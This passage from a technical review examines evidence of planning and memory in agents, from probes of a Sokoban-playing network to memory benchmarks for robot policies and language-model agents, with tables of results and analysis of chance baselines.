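Evidence that an agent plans must come from its internal workings, because a stored plan could produce the same behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

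The agent was a recurrent neural network with three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board. It updated the layers three times before each move. It learned from 250 million moves without a built-in model of the game. Earlier researchers had noticed that agents of this type did better with extra time to compute, as a planner would, but learned rules of thumb might have produced the same improvement.

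Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They trained linear probes to predict two things about each square from the network's 32 numbers for it:

- whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction
- whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction

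The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. Their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with small gaps. During the first few moves of a game, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, the network first marked a short route that was impossible and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The experimenters also forced the agent to stand still for its first five moves in 1,000 games. The board didn't change, but the probes' predictions of what the agent would do later became more accurate with the extra updates.

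A probe can find information that an agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues then changed the supposed plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. At each step, they added the pattern for "never" to the network at squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for the required direction at one square at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had passed it. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type and compared the probes' patterns with patterns from untrained probes.

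| Layer changed | Agent's own route: trained probe | Agent's own route: untrained probe | Route of a box: trained probe | Route of a box: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent completed the long route although the experimenters had marked only its beginning. In the examples they show, the rest of the internal plan changed to match. This is strong evidence that the patterns guide behaviour over many moves. The results for boxes are less clear, especially in the first layer. The effects of the untrained patterns also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across the five tried, so some must have diverted the agent quite often.

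The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker than the evidence that it forms them. It is mainly examples of the network dropping a bad route, and Bush and colleagues describe it as qualitative. Their interpretation is also supported by a result from the first 50 million moves of training, when the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

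None of this shows that the agent has a world model in the full sense that Richens and colleagues use. The probes recover the agent's expected actions and where those actions will move the boxes, but not what every possible action would do. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to Sokoban either, because a box stuck in a corner can never be moved out.

Sokoban doesn't require memory of past events, because the board shows everything that matters for the next move. The network instead uses its internal state to continue a calculation from one move to the next. In an appendix, Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built on a ResNet, a kind of network that carries nothing over between moves. If that evidence holds, the agent is a reactive controller that learned to plan. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

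### A walking robot that plans when it is stuck

Planning can also be a small addition to a controller that already works without it. *ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems* (2017) describes a simulated six-legged robot modelled on the stick insect. Each leg has three joints, so the robot must control 18 joint movements, 12 more than it needs to set its body's position and orientation. It must keep choosing among possible combinations of joint movements as it crosses uneven ground.

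The basic controller, Walknet, has no central planner. Each leg has its own controller, which alternates between pushing against the ground to move the body forward and swinging the leg through the air. A leg starts to swing when it has moved back to a certain position, and starts to push when it touches the ground. Neighbouring legs exchange a few signals. For instance, a swinging leg sends a signal that keeps the leg in front from lifting.

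The designers use "reactive" to mean "unplanned", but this controller does have internal state. Small self-sustaining units keep the leg in one phase until a sensor signal switches it to the other. The same touch on a leg triggers a lifting reflex during a swing but not while the leg is on the ground.

The controller also contains a model of the robot's body, a network that helps coordinate the joints during normal walking. When the usual behaviours can't solve a problem, an additional network selects a behaviour normally used in a different situation. The choice is partly random and partly based on the layout of the body. The robot then tests the behaviour on the body model without moving its legs, and carries it out only if the test succeeds.

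According to the designers, this addition needs only a few artificial neurons and finds solutions the basic controller could not. The robot already used the body model at every step before it could plan. It began planning when the designers let the same model run without moving the legs, so that the robot could try a movement and reject it without falling over.

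## What current robots and language-model agents show

Many current robots choose their movements from little more than the present camera image. They run vision-language-action policies, which are neural networks that turn images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the plate", into movements. Most of these policies learn by imitating recordings of successful attempts. The proof about the junction implies that such a policy should do no better than guess when the right movement depends on something that has left the image.

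Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026), in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, list how many camera images some well-known policies receive at once: one for OpenVLA, two for Octo, six for RT-1 and 16 for RoboVLMs. At ten images per second, the rate in the paper's tests, 16 images cover only 1.6 seconds.

Many policies also predict several movements from one image and carry them out without using a new image. The movements not yet carried out are internal state under the definition used here, because an earlier image determined them. In the tests by Cherepanov and colleagues, this state lasts for eight movements, or 0.8 seconds, which would be enough to solve the cue-and-junction task only if the corridor were very short.

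### A comparison with guessing

Cherepanov and colleagues built 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm, 80 of which hide a cue that the action depends on. In one, the robot sees a coloured cube and later has to choose the matching cube from five. They trained π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on 14 of the tasks and ran 20 trials of each. The policy received the current images from two cameras and the arm's current position, but no earlier observations.

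Seven of the 14 tasks require a choice among equally likely candidates. π0.5 succeeded in 33 of the 140 trials on these tasks. A policy that handled the objects perfectly and always guessed would succeed in 35.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.1. In the task with five colours, π0.5 was right in 5 of 20 trials, and guessing would be right in 4 on average.

π0.5's 33 successes in 140 trials look much better when compared with an arm that moves at random, which succeeded only once in 4,500 trials across all 90 tasks. But this gap is weak evidence of memory, because most of it comes from skill at handling objects, which doesn't require remembering the cue.

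The comparison leaves open the possibility that π0.5 used the cue. If it fumbled 30% of its attempts, guessing would produce only about 25 successes, and 33 would suggest some use of the cue. Cherepanov and colleagues claim only that they found no clear evidence that it did. They also acknowledge that a robot might store a cue in its posture, as the wall-following robot does in the corridor. Some of their tasks make this harder by preventing the arm from moving while the cue is visible or during the wait.

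### The same policy with and without memory

If missing information causes these failures, adding memory to the same policy should reduce them. *μVLA* (2026) added a recurrent memory, which carries numbers over from step to step, to a version of OpenVLA. *BridgeVLA++* (2026) and *MemBodied* (2026) both used *RMBench* (2026), a set of nine memory tasks for a two-armed robot. *BridgeVLA++* added memory to an earlier policy, BridgeVLA, trained it on 50 demonstrations per task and tested it in 100 trials of each task. *MemBodied* added a different kind of recurrent memory to π0.5 and also tested it on real robots.

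| Project | Tasks | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μVLA* | 5 simulated tasks used in training | 42% | 84% |
| *μVLA* | 18 simulated tasks not used in training | 7% | 23% |
| *BridgeVLA++* | All 9 RMBench tasks | 18.9% | 96.0% |
| *MemBodied* | 5 RMBench tasks | 12.4% | 48.0% |
| *MemBodied* | 3 tasks on real robots | 3.3% | 26.7% |

Memory improved the average in every row, and the gain in *BridgeVLA++* is far too large to be due to chance. The lower figures are harder to interpret without a chance level for each task. A success rate of 23% is about what guessing among five objects would give, although guessing would succeed much less often on some memory tasks.

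Internal state alone is also not enough. *MemBodied* reports that π0, an earlier policy from the same company, scored 16.8% on the five RMBench tasks with a plain recurrent memory and 33.2 percentage points higher with MemBodied's own memory. Both versions could carry information forward, so the difference lay in what they stored or how they used it.

### How added history can do harm

Extra observations can make a policy trained by imitation worse, although in theory they can't make the best possible policy worse, because an agent can always ignore them. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, compared four versions of one policy on a real two-armed robot. The first received only the current images, and the second also received past images sampled at regular intervals. The third had the same history as the second but also learned to predict its own past actions. The fourth received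 the current images and a few selected past ones, called keyframes.

| Task | Current images only | Plain history | History and past-action prediction | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in six drawers | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl, then press a button | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap one of two mugs in a coffee machine | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
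| Sort a stack of three pieces and rebuild it | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

The policy that received only the current images failed much as the argument predicts. It repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer, and often pressed the button after one handful. If one handful in the bowl looked the same as two, a reactive policy could stop after exactly two in at most a quarter of trials. This policy did so in 40%, which suggests that it made some use of how full the bowl looked, unless it was lucky.

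The policy with plain history made different mistakes. It sometimes carried an empty gripper to the bowl and opened it there, or tried to grasp again after a successful grasp, as if it were replaying a demonstration.

In demonstrations, the gripper nearly always opens after a person moves a handful of marshmallows towards the bowl. A network can therefore predict the next movement from the recent ones without checking whether the gripper is full. This works on the recordings but fails as soon as the robot misses a grasp. The robot's history then differs from anything in training, and each further mistake increases the difference. Sobol Mark and colleagues argue that recordings can cover only a tiny share of the possible histories.

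A simulated task supports this explanation. The robot had to enter a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions changed between trials, so it had to keep track of how many digits it had entered. The experimenters trained the network to report this number as well as to act. Its reports became more accurate on recordings it had not been trained on, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and success at the task fell from 56% to 19%.

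Keyframes reduce the problem by removing most of the history. A separate vision-language model checks the camera image once a second for an important event, such as a drawer opening. Two attempts that differ only in their failed grasps can then give the policy the same input. More data can also help. In the mug task, the policy with plain history matched the one with keyframes once it had enough demonstrations.

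The evidence that past images harmed the real robot's performance is modest. The marshmallow results are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 trials per version, so the drop from 40% to 25% may be a difference of only three successes. On average, plain history did about as badly as no history. The safer conclusion is that past images did not reliably help, rather than that they usually do harm.

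Policies can also make too little use of the past. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found this in diffusion policies, a newer type that generates movements by gradually refining random noise. Even with a long history in the input, their actions depended less on their earlier actions than the demonstrators' did. The paper contrasts this with the "copycat" fault, in which a policy relies too heavily on its own earlier actions.

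### Remembered objects that move

The tests so far mostly concern facts that stay true once the robot has seen them. *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes both fixed and changing facts in ten memory tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. It tests six policies trained on demonstrations and three multimodal language models, which issue commands such as "move the gripper to this position". The language models had no training on the tasks, but they could retrieve any earlier image from the same trial.

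OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52.7% of its trials on the memory tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon reached 11.0% and 4.3% with the same tools and access to earlier images. The six trained policies scored between 0.9% and 5.4%. The table gives results from 30 trials per task for GPT-6 Astra and 300 for each trained policy.

| What the robot must remember | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
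|---|---|---|
| Which cells of a board are forbidden | 100% | 10% |
| Pictures on cards that turn face down | 93% | 18% |
| What each unmarked button does | 77% | 9.3% |
| Which objects appeared in earlier batches | 73% | 6.7% |
| Which number each object stands for | 63% | 1% |
| Feedback on earlier arrangements of blocks | 53% | 14% |
| Meal orders, including later additions | 43% | 1% |
| Coloured slots on a tray that then rotates | 23% | 0.7% |
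| The order of a stack of steamer baskets | 0% | 15% |
| A workpiece under covers that change places, and its route | 0% | 0% |

Two of the trained policies are world-action models, which combine control with predictions of how the scene will change. One of them, InternW0, was the best trained policy overall but reached only 5.4%, so prediction evidently did not make up for missing memory.

Some of the trained policies' successes may not involve memory. In the card game, a mismatch carries no penalty, so a robot can turn cards at random until every pair matches. With n pairs this takes n² attempts on average, which is four at the easiest level and 64 at the hardest. The block task allows five attempts to put three blocks in the right order, and there are six possible orders. A robot that handled the blocks perfectly and tried a random order each time would succeed in 60% of trials with three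 blocks and about 29% across all three levels. Retries help an agent without memory in these tasks, as they do in ForkWorld.

The forbidden cells provide better evidence. They light up briefly at the start, and touching one makes success impossible. GPT-6 Astra avoided them in all 30 trials, on routes that typically needed at least six to 14 correct steps.

π0.5 succeeded in 82 of 1,500 trials on the memory tasks, but in only 23 of 1,500 when the clutter, lighting and table surfaces were new. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell only from 54.7% to 50.7%. Huang and colleagues take drops like π0.5's to mean that the trained policies lose their memory when a scene looks different. But a policy that receives only recent images has little memory in the first place, so poorer perception or handling may explain much of the drop.

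### Why a stored image is not enough

Huang and colleagues conclude that no system they tested reliably kept track of objects that had moved. Suppose a workpiece lies under the left of three identical covers. Someone swaps the left and middle covers, then the middle and right ones. The workpiece is now on the right, but an image from before the swaps shows it on the left. The agent cannot see the workpiece, so it has to work out the new position from the swaps and the rule that a covered object moves with its cover.

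An agent tracking a hidden object through a series of swaps can work out the object's position after each swap, or it can store the starting position and every swap and work out the final position at the end. A complete record is enough only if the agent also has a rule for how hidden objects move. This rule is a small world model because it predicts where a swap will take the object.

A robot that is free to move can also use its body to keep track of the correct cover. It could hold its gripper above that cover and follow it through the swaps. The gripper's position would then indicate which cover is correct, and a reactive rule could keep that position up to date.

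GPT-6 Astra may have remembered the layout but ignored or guessed the tray's rotation. Suppose that the tray can stop in four equally likely orientations and the slots look alike by then. An agent making this mistake would succeed in about a quarter of trials, close to the observed 23%. An agent that had also forgotten the layout would place all four blocks correctly in only one trial in 24.

The two scores of zero are weaker evidence about updating. In the basket task, trained policies with little or no memory did better than GPT-6 Astra, so it probably had trouble handling the baskets. In the workpiece task, an agent that lost track completely could still uncover the right object by luck. Even with six covers to choose from, the chance of 30 wrong guesses in a row is below 1%, so GPT-6 Astra must also have had some other problem, perhaps with the handling or the route.

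Policies trained with memory suggest that robots can learn to keep track of what they can't currently see. *MemoryVAM* (2026) reports 75% success in a shell game with a real robot; with three cups, guessing would succeed one time in three. On RoboMME, a set of 16 memory tasks, a policy that received a sample of past images reached 44.5%. *EvoMem-VLA* (2026), whose memory tracks changes in the state of the task, reached 82.0%. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined a running summary with retrieved images and reached 49.2% on the same tasks. On a real robot, this system raised success from 37.5% to 62.5%, with the largest gains when the robot had to repeat an action and track its progress. These systems differ in more than how they update their memory, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the update method.

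### The transcript as memory

GPT-6 Astra can use earlier events in these tasks although its weights do not change between steps. It computes each output from the text and images in its input. Before each new step, the surrounding program supplies the earlier commands and results again, along with the latest observation. A file of notes can also preserve information between steps, if the agent writes to it and later reads it.

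Whether such an agent is reactive depends on whether we count the transcript as part of it, as with the slip of paper. An experimenter can reset or swap this memory by deleting or changing a line, as long as nothing else in the transcript carries the same information.

A transcript grows with every step, so for long tasks designers have to shorten it, summarise it or retrieve only parts of it. *MemoWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 memory systems on five sets of questions about long interactions, such as sessions on websites. The table gives the averages for six of the systems.

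| Memory system | Correct answers | Storage per observation, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| RAG (retrieves stored records related to the question) | 39.2% | 1,518 |
| MemGPT | 39.8% | 1,516 |
| A-Mem | 38.9% | 29 |
| SimpleMem | 31.0% | 15 |
| MIRIX | 35.2% | 13 |
| MemoWM | 42.4% | 6 |

Shortening the record did not always reduce accuracy much. A-Mem answered almost as many questions correctly as RAG with about 2% of the storage, while SimpleMem's accuracy was eight percentage points lower. Records of the same size can also differ in usefulness. On one of the five sets, RAG and a system called MEM1 both stored about 5,600 bits per observation, but RAG answered 45% of the questions correctly and MEM1 answered 15%.

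### Storing only what a model cannot predict

MemoWM uses a world model to decide which parts of each observation to leave out of memory. It turns the observation into a list of discrete values, and the world model predicts each value from the reconstructed history and the agent's actions. When MemoWM later recalls the observation, it runs the model again and fills each gap with the most likely value.

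Storing a value takes fewer bits when the model assigns it a higher probability. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a value with predicted probability p. If a web agent presses "pay" and the model assigns a 99% probability to the payment going through, recording a success takes about 0.01 bits and recording a failure takes about 6.6.

The payment still has to be recorded, because a wrong guess about it could matter a great deal. MemoWM therefore compares the risk of leaving a value out with the expected cost of storing it, and stores the value if

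(chance of a wrong prediction) × (harm from a wrong prediction) ≥ λ × (expected cost in bits)

Here λ sets how much storage matters relative to accuracy. The system estimates the harm from earlier questions and answers. The table gives an invented example with λ = 0.5.

| Value | Chance of error | Harm from an error | Risk | Expected cost × λ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the payment went through | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.04 | Store |
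| Whether the page layout stayed the same | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.04 | Leave out |
| Which of four equally likely adverts appeared | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Leave out |

The advert is the least predictable of the three values, but no question depends on it. A system that stored only values it failed to predict would keep the advert and might not keep the payment value.

In the cue-and-junction task, a world model could predict the corridor and the junction, so the agent would not have to store either. But the model could not predict which light comes on, so the agent would still have to store one bit, however good the model was. A world model can reduce the memory a task requires, but it can't supply information about a random event in the past.

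MemoWM stored 53.9% less per observation than MIRIX, the system with the next-lowest storage. It also had the highest average accuracy, though other systems were more accurate on three of the five sets of questions. The storage figures leave out the world model itself, which is worth storing only if the agent uses it for enough observations. Zeng and colleagues found that larger models become worthwhile as the number of stored interactions grows. Their tests measure how well a system answers questions about the past, which is easier to score than whether an agent acts on the answers.

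### Telling the causes of failure apart

An agent may fail because it never stored the information, stored it but did not use it, or used it without updating it. A game with three cups can distinguish these failures. The experimenter puts a prize under one cup, then swaps either the two empty cups or the prize's cup and an empty one. The table assumes that the agent handles the cups perfectly and guesses when it has no information about where the prize is.

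| Fault | Success if the prize stays | Success if the prize moves | Location in the agent's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stored | 33% | 33% | None |
| Stored but not used | 33% | 33% | Starting location |
| Used but not updated | 100% | 0% | Starting location |
| No fault | 100% | 100% | Present location |

As with the two cues in the corridor, the experimenter should report trials in which the prize moved separately from those in which it stayed, because an agent that never updates its memory would score 50% overall if the prize moved in half of them. To distinguish an unused memory from a missing one, the experimenter also has to examine the memory itself. The experimenter can read a transcript directly, but needs a probe and then a reset-and-swap test for a neural network.

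π0.5 in the tests by Cherepanov and colleagues is the clearest case of information that was never stored, because the policy kept no past observations. The policy with plain history in the marshmallow task had the relevant images in its input but often did not use them properly. GPT-6 Astra's results with the rotating tray fit a memory that it did not update, although only the pattern of its errors could confirm this.

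The failure labels in *Mind2Act World* do not make all of these distinctions. Huang and colleagues label the first error that a robot could not recover from. They attribute 1,011 of InternW0's 8,220 failures to misremembered information, a label that could cover both a missing memory and an unused one. They use separate labels for wrong predictions about the scene and for failures to change an action after feedback. They attribute 55% of GPT-6 Astra's failures to physical execution, which better memory would not prevent.

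*μVLA* describes an experiment that can distinguish storing a memory from updating it. In some trials, the experimenters froze the policy's memory after the first step. This should do little harm if the robot only has to remember a colour it saw in that step, but it should ruin performance in a shell game, where the memory has to change each time two cups trade places. In other trials, they replaced the memory with random noise. Like a reset, this provides weaker evidence than a memory swap.

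Huang and colleagues plan a further test that gives the system the facts it would otherwise have to remember. If it then succeeds, its memory was the problem. If it still fails, as some networks in ForkWorld did even when given the name of the domain, something else is wrong too.
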